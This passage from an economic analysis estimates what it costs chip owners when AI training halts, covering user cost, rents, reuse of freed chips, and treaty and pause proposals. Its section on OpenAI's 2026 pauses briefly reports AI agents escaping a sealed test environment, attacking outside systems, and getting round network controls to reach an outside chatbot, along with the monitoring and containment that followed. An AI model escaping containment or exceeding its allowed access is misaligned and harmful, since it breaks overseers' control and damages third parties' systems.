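where w is the part of the loss that idling prevents. For an H100 that fails at the rate seen in the Delta cluster, w is about 0.008, which lowers the monthly idle cost by less than 0.1% of the chip's value. Obsolescence makes idleness expensive because a chip cannot save its best years for later.

The table shows the monthly idle cost as a share of the chip's current value, ignoring w.

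| Interest rate (r) | d = 0.20 (loses 18% a year) | d = 0.30 (26%) | d = 0.40 (33%) | d = 0.50 (39%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| 15% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 5.4% |

Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that chips have a useful life of only one to three years. If a chip lost its value evenly over one year, its first idle month would cost 9.2% of the purchase price, including 10% annual interest. That falls to 3.6% over three years and 2.2% over the six years that many companies use in their accounts. A one-year life is very unlikely, given the evidence of old chips that still earn several times their running costs.

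A higher d raises the idle cost as a share of the chip's value, but it also makes that value fall faster. For the $40,000 chip, the two effects cancel out after about two and a half years.

| Age of the chip | Monthly idle cost, d = 0.20 | Monthly idle cost, d = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| New | $1,000 | $1,670 |
| 1 year | $820 | $1,120 |
| 2 years | $670 | $750 |
| 3 years | $550 | $500 |
| 4 years | $450 | $340 |

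Rapid obsolescence makes it more expensive to idle a new chip and cheaper to idle an old one. Any estimate for a cluster therefore has to start with what its chips are worth now, since the purchase price can be badly out of date.

### Checking the rule against the market

Idling an H100 that would otherwise be busy 70% of the time costs about $1,130 a month. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis put the chip's rent on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour. At that rate, it would earn about $1,200 for 511 busy hours in a month of about 730. Switching it off saves about $70 of electricity at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. Avoided wear would reduce the loss by another $13 or so.

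Leaving an idle chip on saves less electricity than switching it off. Kingsley cites measurements in which the power a GPU draws regardless of workload made up a median of 52% of the energy used to answer a request. Even so, the difference is a few tens of dollars a month.

For a chip worth $18,500, the user cost is $460 a month in the slow case and $770 in the fast case. The market figure is 1.5 to 2.5 times as high.

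Part of the gap arises because the rent also covers a share of a server, a network and a building with power and cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of the facility, land and utility works at $12 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, or $12,000 per kilowatt. An H100 with its share of the server needs 1.3 kilowatts, so its part of the building costs about $15,600. Epoch AI uses a yearly charge of 13% for facilities, which comes to $170 a month. That leaves $960 of the $1,130 for the hardware.

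Servers and networking add perhaps a third to the cost of the chip, as in Zeoli's example of a $40,000 H100. Adding a third to $18,500 gives $24,700, which implies a user cost of $620 to $1,030 a month. The market figure of $960 is within that range, so the two methods agree at second-hand prices.

They disagree when the chip is valued at the cost of replacing its performance. At the end of 2025, enough GB300 capacity to match an H100's performance on paper cost $11,200. Adding a third for servers and networking gives a user cost of $370 to $620 a month, which is $340 to $590 less than the market figure. The most likely explanation is the 2026 shortage, which raised both the H100's second-hand price and its rent. In September, 정 reported that companies unable to get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips were turning to H100s.

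The size of this gap is uncertain. If servers and networking double the cost of the new chips, the gap almost disappears in the fast case. But a customer with a one-year contract pays for all 730 hours of the month, however many it uses, so the owner would receive about $510 more than in the calculation above, and the gap would grow by that amount.

Jorgenson's rule holds even when chips are scarce, as long as V is the chip's value in use. The always-busy H100 in the earlier resale example is worth $44,300 to its owner when new and at first earns $18,000 a year, or 41% of that value. Interest accounts for about 10 percentage points and loss of value for the other 31. Earnings differ from the sum of interest and loss of value only when V is the price of a substitute that the owner can't buy.

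The gap is much larger at list prices. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack with 72 GB200-generation GPUs costs about $4.5 million to deploy, two-thirds of which is for the rack itself. Major cloud companies quoted rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for such a rack, which costs about $0.2 million a year to run. At those prices the investment pays for itself in about a year. The user cost is $1.7 million a year, with d at 0.40 for the rack and Epoch AI's 13% charge for everything else. The quoted rents are therefore roughly four to six times what they would be in a competitive market, though this comparison assumes that the rack is always rented and ignores the cloud company's overheads.

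Large customers pay much less than list price. AI labs often sign four- or five-year contracts for clusters of 50 megawatts or more, and SemiAnalysis reports that most of these deals give the owner a yearly return in the teens. Raising r from 10% to 15% increases the monthly user cost in the fast case from 4.2% to 4.6% of the chip's value. Rents on long contracts therefore seem close to user cost, while list prices include a large premium for scarcity and for the right to leave at any time.

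### How much do rent and utilization matter?

The table shows the monthly cost of leaving one H100 idle, after subtracting electricity at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. The October 2026 rents come from EconoTimes, which based its median advertised rent on 36 listings. The highest rent is Amazon's on-demand price in July 2026, which *Joules-to-GDP* gives as $55.04 an hour for eight H100s.

| H100 rent per hour | Busy 50% of the time | Busy 70% | Busy 100% |
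|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | $570 | $800 | $1,140 |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | $810 | $1,130 | $1,620 |
| $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | $950 | $1,330 | $1,900 |
| $3.53 (advertised, October 2026) | $1,240 | $1,730 | $2,480 |
| $6.88 (Amazon on demand, July 2026) | $2,460 | $3,450 | $4,920 |

The highest figure is almost nine times the lowest, a much wider spread than any plausible choice of r and d produces. In the top row, the rents owners actually received are closer to $2.74 than to $6.88, since most chips by value are on negotiated contracts. Utilization matters because the owner loses only the hours that would have been sold without the halt. In Kingsley's model, even a site with plenty of customers can bill for only about 60% of its theoretical capacity, after idle time, spare capacity for busy periods, repairs and rejected work.

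### From one chip to a gigawatt

The next table multiplies these figures by 100,000. A cluster of that many H100s needs about 130 megawatts for its computing equipment.

| Method | One H100, per month | 100,000 H100s, per month |
|---|---|---|
| User cost, chip valued at $11,200 (replacement) | $280 to $470 | $28 million to $47 million |
| User cost, chip valued at $18,500 (second-hand) | $460 to $770 | $46 million to $77 million |
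| Contract rent of $2.35, busy 70% of the time | $1,130 | $113 million |
| Amazon's on-demand price, busy 70% of the time | $3,450 | $345 million |

The user cost rows cover only the chips, while the rent rows also include the servers, network and building. The last row is too high for a cluster of this size because no owner could find on-demand customers for 100,000 extra H100s without cutting the price. A better estimate of the owner's loss in the March 2026 market is $113 million, but that holds only if the chips already had customers at $2.35.

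A new site with a gigawatt of computing equipment holds about 480,000 GB300s, based on SemiAnalysis's figures for smaller clusters. Epoch AI estimates that such a site costs $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networking. If the servers and networking lose value as fast as the chips do, idling them costs $650 million a month in the slow case and $1.08 billion in the fast case. The facility adds $130 million a month.

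The building, cooling and power connection can house a new generation of chips after a halt, so the owner loses some months of their use but little of their value. But if power is scarce, an idle building may cost far more than $130 million a month, because another company would pay a premium for its grid connection.

Epoch AI's own model of a one-gigawatt site gives a lower figure for the hardware, at 24% of the cost of servers and networking each year, or $520 million a month. This figure spreads the cost and interest evenly over the equipment's life, so it understates the loss in value of new chips and overstates that of old ones. With everything included, the site costs $13 billion a year if the computing equipment is assumed to last three years and $7 billion if it is assumed to last seven.

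Estimates based on market prices for the newest chips are much higher. B300s rented for $10.85 an hour in late November 2026. At that price, 480,000 chips in use 70% of the time would bring in about $2.7 billion a month, more than twice the user cost of the whole site in the fast case. Most of the difference would disappear if anyone tried to rent out a gigawatt of chips at once.

### Charging a training run for its chips

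*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) addresses a related problem: how much of a chip's price to count in the cost of a past training run. It charges each run for the chip value that the run uses up. Charging the full purchase price would be far too much, because a lab that owns its chips can use them again after the run.

Suppose a lab trains a model for three months on 20,000 H100s worth $18,500 each, or $370 million in total. With d at 0.40, the chips lose about $35 million during the run. Interest at 10% would add about $9 million, bringing the total close to the user cost. If the lab had left the chips idle, it would have given up about $68 million at the contract rent of $2.35.

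The $35 million is a reasonable estimate of how much of the chips' value to assign to the run. The chips would lose the same amount during a three-month halt without producing a model, so the figure is not the cost of the halt. In a competitive market it would still be fairly close to the idle cost, at about 80% of user cost in the fast case and two-thirds in the slow one. In the March 2026 market it was only about half of the rent forgone.

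The charge also depends on how much the chips are worth when training begins. The same three months on the same chips would be charged a third less a year later, even if the electricity, computation and resulting model were identical. This is sensible for a history of training costs, since the lab is using up less value. A planner estimating the cost of a halt should instead look at the rents the chips could earn during it.

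### What rent leaves out

A lab that pays $2.35 to rent a chip for an hour of frontier training presumably expects that hour to be worth at least as much, and perhaps many times more. If a halt stops the training, the lab loses this surplus on top of the rent. How much it loses depends on whether it can train the same model later and whether rivals get there first. The lost surplus would be just as large if the lab put every chip to other work, because it comes from the model rather than the chips. OpenAI, for instance, shifted resources to safety when it paused frontier training in August 2026 (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

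Rent can also understate what other users lose. One idle H100 makes little difference to them, because the customer who goes without it was barely willing to pay the going rate. If an owner withdraws 100,000 chips used to answer users' questions, some of the people who lose access would have paid far more. SemiAnalysis, which uses AI coding tools heavily, suggests that such tools may return five to ten times what they cost. A $113 million monthly loss of rent could therefore accompany a considerably larger loss to users.

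Harm to others has the opposite effect. A lab decides how much to pay for training based on the profit it expects, and it has no reason to subtract the risks a dangerous model would create for everyone else. If a month of training on 100,000 H100s produced $113 million of benefits and $200 million of expected harm to outsiders, idling the chips would cost their owner $113 million and leave the world $87 million better off. The case for or against a halt depends largely on the size of these benefits and harms, and neither can be inferred from the price of a chip.

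## Does a training halt leave chips idle?

At March 2026 rents, 100,000 idle H100s cost their owner about $113 million a month, but a halt in training doesn't necessarily leave chips idle. If one lab halts while the rest of the market carries on, its chips can still be used to answer customers' questions, rented to other companies, or used for the lab's own safety research. The cost of the halt therefore depends on how many chips stop training and how many of those are put to other uses.

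### How many chips does a halt free?

Labs rarely publish how they divide their chips. The best recent evidence comes from the economist Li Gan, whose paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports that, in one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. The lab is probably Anthropic, because the paper elsewhere cites the filing for Anthropic's planned share sale. Gan's own model assumes a more even split of computing, with 50% for capability research (work to make models more capable), 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

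A training halt would free less than 73% of a lab's chips. Spending that doesn't serve paying customers presumably includes safety research and staff use of finished models, which a halt needn't stop. Capability research includes many small experiments, which would continue if the halt applied only to the largest training runs. Stopping all capability research might free about half of the chips, and stopping only the largest runs would free fewer.

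Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $1.5 billion a month (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). If half of that paid for capability research, a halt would free about $750 million worth of computing a month.

### Can a training cluster do other work?

Some training chips already run inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training reinforces whatever led to the better attempts. Making the attempts is inference, so a cluster that does this kind of training already has much of the software it needs to serve customers.

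A training cluster has more than enough networking to run inference. Training one model on tens of thousands of chips requires fast links between all of them, while inference requires fast links only within the group of chips that holds one copy of the model. The owner earns nothing on the extra networking while the cluster runs inference. Turning an inference site into a training cluster is much harder.

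Memory is more of a constraint, especially for older chips. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs at least two servers, plus space for the conversations it is handling. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20 terabytes. H100s freed by a halt could serve large models, but they would handle fewer conversations at once and might earn more by running smaller models.

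A data center's distance from its users matters little for text, because a signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometers through optical fiber and back, while a chatbot usually takes seconds to finish an answer. A remote site could still be unsuitable for customers whose data must stay in a particular country.

A training run can save its progress and resume later, so stopping it need not waste the work already done. Switching the cluster to serving customers involves little time copying data, since sending a terabyte to a server at 10 gigabytes per second takes less than two minutes. Most of the time goes to engineers installing and testing the serving software and connecting the cluster to the systems that handle customers' requests. That work could probably take hours if the lab has prepared for it and weeks if it hasn't.

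Security rules may slow the change further. After several AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, labs began to cut their training clusters off from the internet. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic now blocks most outbound internet traffic from its clusters by default. But customers reach a chatbot over the internet, so staff would have to move the freed chips to a different part of the network and remove any unreleased models first. Renting to outsiders is harder still, because the lab has to protect its research from renters, who will want to keep their own data private from the lab. Renting out a whole building would be easier than renting out scattered servers.

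A lab that rents its chips usually has to keep paying for them during a halt, and its contracts may bar it from subletting them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a lower figure for planned spending and adds that the company intends to set up its own data centers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers have made no such commitments. A lab in this position has a strong reason to find other work for the chips freed by a halt. But if the halt also drove customers away, the lab would have even more spare chips and less income to pay for them.

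Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that serves research, model development and customers. But Anthropic also warns in the filing that it could end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence that conversion would fail.

Some AI developers, including SpaceX, already rent chips to other developers. These deals did not follow a training halt, however, and a lab renting out its chips during the surplus of late November 2026 might have had to accept a low price.

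### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In July, some of its models broke out of a sealed test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more secure way to execute code fairly quickly, then went through the other workloads one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it made the announcement.

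Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI's other research and customer products continued during the pause, as did smaller training runs and evaluations. Many workloads involving Astra, then an unreleased model, had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI first moved safety work and alignment work, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend.

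The new safeguards also increased the work for some chips. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored. At that rate, monitoring models that run on 50,000 chips would require another 10,000, even after the pause ends. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose how much of its computing the system covers.

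OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. The $4 million to $15 million that Forlini reports is an outside estimate of the cost of the computing used to investigate the attack, not the cost of the pause. For comparison, leaving 100,000 H100s idle for two weeks would cost about $52 million at March 2026 rents. The number of chips OpenAI left idle, if any, is unknown.

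In September, between the two pauses, OpenAI was short of computing for customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, to protect capacity for existing ones. So there was demand for any chips freed by the hold on its largest run. Either those chips were already in use for other work or OpenAI couldn't easily switch them to customers, but it has not said which.

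The second pause was shorter but stricter. On September 20 an AI agent in training exploited a gap in the network controls to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an account of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that all inference for those models had stopped too. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and OpenAI's API were unaffected.

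Under these terms, the research chips could not simply switch to safety work on the most capable models. They could still run weaker ones, and security testing used at least some computing power before training resumed. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found flaws, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

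The lost training work may have cost OpenAI more than idle chips. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company abandoned the run in which the agent had escaped and planned to start a new one. OpenAI has not disclosed the run's size, but if the run used 20,000 H100s for a month, the lost chip time would be worth about $23 million at March 2026 rental prices. Leaving the same chips idle for the 11-day pause would cost about $8 million.

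Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after similar incidents. Nolan reports that the company had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April. This suggests another obstacle to reusing chips, because a lab that halts for security reasons may need the same engineers both to fix its defenses and to connect freed chips to customers.

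### Should freed chips go to customers or to safety research?

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares six rules for slowing AI development. Two of them pause all dedicated capability research but leave no chips idle. The customer rule, an option listed by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives all computing power to customers. The safety rule leaves the customers' share unchanged and gives all the computing power freed by the pause to safety research. Gan bases the safety rule on an argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that slower development would allow more time for safety work.

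| Use of computing | Full speed | Customer rule | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety research | 5% | 0% | 55% |
| Customers | 45% | 100% | 45% |
| Value of customer services (full speed = 1) | 1.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 |

The last row compares the rules at the start of a pause. It uses Gan's assumption that the value of services rises with the square root of the computing used to provide them, so 2.2 times as much computing makes them worth 49% more. Under both rules, customers also wait longer for better models.

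Under the customer rule, the lab gives up safety research, including the 5% it was already doing. When the pause ends, the lab knows no more about how to make its next model safe. The models already in use remain dangerous, since each month they have another chance to act against their developers' intentions. The pause only postpones the separate danger of training a stronger model.

Under the safety rule, customers go without the extra 49% of services in return for 11 times as much safety research. Nobody knows how much protection that research would provide. In Gan's main scenario, which relies on the AI Futures Project's judgments, devoting all computing to safety research halves the danger from a given model every 2.9 months. Progress would be slower under the safety rule, which devotes 55% of computing to it. If safety research proved much less productive than in this scenario, customers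 would have given up the extra services for little benefit.

The customer rule is easier to enforce. Inspectors would only have to check that no chips train or improve models. Under the safety rule, they would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is difficult because work that makes a model safer can also make it more capable.

A lab can recover part of what it gives up in a pause, but only if it keeps adding chips throughout. In Gan's model, a lab's computing doubles every six months, so after a 12-month pause an eighth of it can do as much capability research as half of it could before. The lab could then follow its original research path a year late and keep more than a third of its computing free for other uses.

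### What does idleness cost after reuse?

Let u be the share of freed chips that find other work, and q the value of that work relative to what the chips would otherwise have earned, after running costs. Then

monthly idle cost = cost of full idleness × (1 − u × q).

If the lab can rent out its freed chips at the going rate, q is close to 1. If it can use them only for its own customers, q is lower, because its other chips already serve the most valuable requests. Under Gan's square-root assumption, if a lab moves 55% of its computing to serving customers, the added chips earn on average about 80% of what the first one would. The table uses both values of q. Its gigawatt figures are the user cost of a new site full of GB300s, including the building.

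| Share of freed chips reused | 100,000 H100s, q = 1 | 100,000 H100s, q = 0.8 | One gigawatt of GB300s, q = 1 | One gigawatt of GB300s, q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $113 million | $113 million | $780 million to $1.21 billion | $780 million to $1.21 billion |
| Half | $57 million | $68 million | $390 million to $605 million | $470 million to $730 million |
| Nine tenths | $11 million | $32 million | $78 million to $121 million | $220 million to $340 million |

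When most chips are put to other uses, the drop in what they earn matters more than the few that stay idle. If nine tenths of the H100s are reused at 80% of their former value, the idle tenth accounts for $11 million of the $32 million loss, and lower earnings on the reused chips account for the other $21 million.

These figures cover only the chips that a halt frees. A lab with 100,000 H100s that uses half of them for capability research would lose half as much. If a halt freed $750 million of Anthropic's computing a month and q were 1, the idle cost would be about $375 million a month with half the chips reused and $75 million with 90% reused. Those losses would be about 14% and 3% of the company's revenue, which averaged $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. They are based on what Anthropic pays for chip time and exclude any profit it loses because its next model arrives late.

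The table also leaves out the time it takes to switch chips to other work. If switching takes two weeks, every freed chip stays idle throughout an 11-day pause, and the lab would do better not to start switching them. In a six-month halt, the same delay lowers average reuse from 90% to 83% and, if q is 1, raises the idle cost from 10% to 17% of the cost of full idleness.

### Halts that forbid other uses

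The terms of a halt can rule out other uses for the chips. Gan's customer rule bars safety research, and OpenAI's September pause stopped inference with its most capable models. A government order or a treaty could even require owners to switch the chips off. None of the chips would then be reused, and their owners would bear the full cost of idleness.

A joint international project might face a similar problem even if its halt permitted other work. Its data centers would probably hold secret models and research, so the governments might refuse to let businesses rent the chips. The governments could reduce this risk in advance by building the cluster in sections that staff can clear of secret data and connect to a separate network.

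The main argument for a complete shutdown is that inspectors can verify it easily. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can tell training from inference. But reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so a lab that is allowed to run its models freely could collect millions of attempts at difficult tasks and train on them after the halt. Inspectors could try to prevent this by allowing only released models and checking that requests come from real customers. They don't have to check any of this if the chips are off. For 100,000 H100s, a complete shutdown costs $81 million to $102 million a month more than a halt in which nine tenths of the chips are used for other work.

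## Would chips keep losing value if everyone halted?

If only one lab halts, it can rent out its freed chips at close to the going rate because other companies still want them. If every lab halted at once, they would all offer chips to the same remaining customers, and rents would fall. But chipmakers would also lose some of their biggest buyers and might bring out better chips more slowly, in which case old chips would earn rent for more years, though less each year.

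### How far could rents fall?

If every lab divided its computing as in Gan's model and moved its capability research chips to customers, customers would have 2.1 times as much computing. Under Gan's square-root assumption, an additional chip would then be worth 31% less. An H100 that rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions in October 2026 would rent for about $1.89. The real fall might be smaller, because many AI chips belong to companies that do little frontier research.

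Rents would fall further if the halt ended the shortage of new chips. Owners could then charge no more than about $1.45 for an H100, the rent that would cover the cost of enough GB300 capacity to do the same work. In a glut, rents could fall below that, toward the shutdown point.

In the discussion below Randaly's *Comments on AI 2027*, Vladimir Nesov estimated that data centers could keep running until rents fell to perhaps 20% to 30% of the level that recovers the investment. For an H100, that is $0.29 to $0.44 an hour, close to the $0.34 it costs to run at 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nesov based his estimate on owning and running a data center over its lifetime costing only 10% to 20% more than building and equipping it. Running costs would then be only 9% to 17% of the total, which implies a lower floor, so his estimate leaves owners some margin.

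Randaly, who wrote the critique under a pseudonym, objected that negotiating leases, going through bankruptcy and adapting specialized hardware could cause long delays. Some chips might therefore stand idle even when rents were above running costs. But rents across the whole market are unlikely to stay as low as the H100's running cost for long, because the least efficient chips would shut down first, reducing supply and supporting rents for the rest.

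A training halt could lower the value of H100s more than that of newer chips, because it would remove the work for which H100s are most competitive. SemiAnalysis reports that some of the largest models run best on GB300 racks, while H100s can still offer the best value for training.

A fall in rent shifts money from chip owners to their customers. It is not an idle cost, because computing is lost only if chips stand idle. If the rent of 100,000 fully used H100s fell from $2.74 to $1.45 per chip-hour, their owners would lose $1.1 billion a year and their customers would save the same amount.

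### Would better chips still arrive?

Nesov expected an hour on today's chips to become 5 to 10 times less valuable within several years. At Epoch AI's 49% annual growth in computing per dollar, a drop that large would take four to six years. Randaly replied that if nobody bought data center GPUs, progress would fall to zero or even reverse, because chipmakers would stop production and lose know-how that exists only in their staff's experience.

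Randaly assumes more than a training halt, since companies would still need chips to run finished models. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter, $115.8 billion, was about as large as the data center revenue that Kshirsagar cited for a whole year. If sales fell by 75%, Nvidia would still take in about that much each year. It was developing new generations of chips when its revenue was at that level, so a large fall in demand would not necessarily stop chips from improving.

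Chipmakers would also keep competing. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon would still have reason to offer cheaper computing to companies that serve AI models, even if no lab was training a better one. But they might well invest less, and they would probably put more effort into chips for inference.

Nvidia designs its chips years before it sells them, and Vera Rubin is already on the market, so a one-year halt would have little effect on the chips released during it. It could delay later generations, but training might have resumed by then.

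Old chips can lose value even without new designs. If Nvidia responded to weak demand by halving the price of the GB300, matching an H100's rated performance with the newer chip would cost $5,600 instead of $11,200. Nvidia's margins are high enough to allow such a cut, so a universal halt could make old chips cheaper to replace even while slowing technical progress.

### The same fleet with and without progress

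A fleet of 100,000 of the $40,000 chips from the earlier examples costs $4 billion new. If computing per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year during a worldwide halt in training, buying the same computing power will cost $1.8 billion after two years.

If progress stops completely, a new chip will cost as much in two years as it does now. The old chips will then be worth less than new ones only because they have fewer working years left. With an eight-year working life, constant rents and 10% interest, a two-year-old chip is worth 82% of a new one, so the fleet is worth $3.3 billion.

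Both figures assume that after two years rents are high enough for companies to buy new chips. The last column of the table instead assumes that a glut holds rents at running cost until the end of the fourth year, after which rents recover.

| Chip progress | Value after two years, no glut from then on | Value after two years, glut lasts two more years |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at 49% a year | $1.8 billion | $0.7 billion |
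| Stops | $3.3 billion | $2.0 billion |

The two forces are of similar size in this example. A fleet that faces two more years of glut but no progress is worth slightly more than one that faces progress but no glut. The worst outcome for owners is a glut in which better chips keep arriving. (The figures for continued progress ignore aging, which would lower them by 3% and 12%.)

Idling a chip also costs less when progress stops. To break even on a new $40,000 chip, an owner needs to earn about $20,000 a year after running costs if chips keep improving at the present rate. Without progress, the owner needs only about $7,100 a year, because the chip will earn steadily for eight years. In a competitive market, the monthly cost of idling would fall from $1,670 to about $600. If the chip wore out only when running, the owner would lose only the interest, about $330 a month.

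### What proposed agreements would do to old chips

Whether chips keep improving during a universal halt depends partly on its terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. MIRI campaigns for such a halt. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, describes a "pause button", a set of controls that would let governments stop large training runs. Other people have called for a moratorium on producing and selling new AI accelerators.

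| Proposal | Terms that lower the value of old chips | Terms that raise it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Ban on large training runs; chips switched off if inspectors cannot verify their use; limits on transfers and on resale of parts | Ban on designing better AI chips; possible cap on production |
| Pause button | Caps on computing per chip; licenses that expire; limits on linking chips | Production quotas and licenses for chipmakers |
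| Moratorium on new accelerators | None directly | No new chips to compete with old ones |

MIRI's treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, slightly less than some models near the frontier used in 2025. Companies could still run existing models. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility open to inspection. They would need approval to transfer chips, and sales to countries outside the treaty would normally be refused. These rules would shrink the resale market even if rental prices held up.

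The ban on chip research, by contrast, would eventually help chips keep their value. It covers designing more powerful or efficient AI chips and improving how they are made. An H100 would still lose value at first, because chipmakers could keep producing existing designs that are better. Once those chips were plentiful, obsolescence would largely stop. The cap on production could slow the spread of these better chips, since it would allow only the replacement of aging chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, estimates that about three factories make the main processors for all AI chips, so inspectors could probably enforce a cap.

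The treaty's harshest term for owners requires them to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Scher and colleagues think that once monitoring devices had been developed, engineers could retrofit chips with them within one to two years, if inspectors were already tracking the chips. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to stay off. If chips kept improving, leaving a new $40,000 chip idle for two years would cost its owner about $27,500 in lost earnings. If chips stopped improving and the idle chip did not age, the cost would be about $8,000 in interest. The ban on chip research would therefore make the shutdown much cheaper, provided the chip had customers when it restarted.

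Some owners might receive compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could gather chips into monitored sites using eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use in return for payment. The treaty would change the chips' market value, so owners and the government might disagree about whether to base the payment on the price before or after the treaty was announced.

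The pause button would protect old chips less because it doesn't ban better designs. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare its production quotas to OPEC's coordination of oil output. By limiting supply, the quotas would support the price of chips already in use. But if regulators counted chips rather than computing power, manufacturers would have a strong reason to make each chip more powerful, and old chips would keep falling behind new ones.

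The controls on use would affect some chips more than others. Limits on how many chips can work together would greatly restrict training but have little effect on serving small models. Under the licensing scheme, a chip would stop or slow down after a fixed amount of computing until its owner obtained a new license. Buyers would pay less for a chip that a regulator could disable, even if the regulator had always renewed the license.

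A moratorium on new accelerators would probably raise the value of old chips most. It would freeze supply while demand for inference kept growing, and labs could keep training on the chips they had unless governments separately banned that. Scher and colleagues considered a production ban but left it out of their draft because society would lose the benefits of using new chips. They also considered destroying existing chips, which would take longer to undo if a country broke the agreement. The surviving chips would be scarcer and could rent for more, but without compensation, the owners of the destroyed chips would lose their full value.

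### Fleets that lost their main use

No government has halted AI training worldwide, so the closest evidence comes from other markets where a large fleet suddenly lost its main source of income. The table gives prices before and after three such shocks.

| Equipment | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 graphics card, eBay | $665 (August 2022) | $562 (October 2022) | –15% |
| RX 5700 XT graphics card, eBay | $276 (August 2022) | $177 (October 2022) | –36% |
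| Antminer S9, China | About $380 | $228 (a month later, 2021) | –40% |
| Antminer S9, North America | About $520 | $324 (a month later, 2021) | –38% |
| Antminer S19 | $6,176 (June 15, 2021) | $4,632 (June 23, 2021) | –25% |
| H100, Chinese black market | Up to $28,000 at the peak | No figure for 2025 | Unknown |

**Graphics cards after Ethereum mining.** The cryptocurrency network Ethereum paid people for calculations that graphics cards do well until September 2022, when it switched to a system that doesn't need those calculations, a change known as the Merge. In the boom of spring 2021, an RTX 3080 earned more than $22 a day and sold for $2,235, according to Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023). Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge* reports that about 20 million graphics cards had been mining Ethereum and that most could earn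 less than $0.50 a day after the Merge.

Most of the fall in price came before the Merge. The RTX 3080 had dropped to $728 by June 2022 and to $609 in the two weeks before it. Owners knew the Merge was coming, and Hashrate Index notes that many sold their equipment early. Cryptocurrency prices had also collapsed. A merchant in Shanghai told the journalist Ann Cao that the card had fallen from about 8,000 yuan to 5,000 yuan in three months (*Ethereum Merge pushes GPU prices in China to ‘lowest level’*).

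The Merge also coincided with a new generation of cards, Nvidia's RTX 40 series. TechSpot found that the retail prices of two flagship models fell by more than 20% around the announcement of that series. By November the RTX 3080 had recovered to $594 on eBay, while the older RX 5700 XT had fallen to $167. Tom's Hardware's *Retail Nvidia RTX 30-Series GPU Prices Are on the Rise* shows that shops were charging 33% more for an RTX 3090 than a month earlier.

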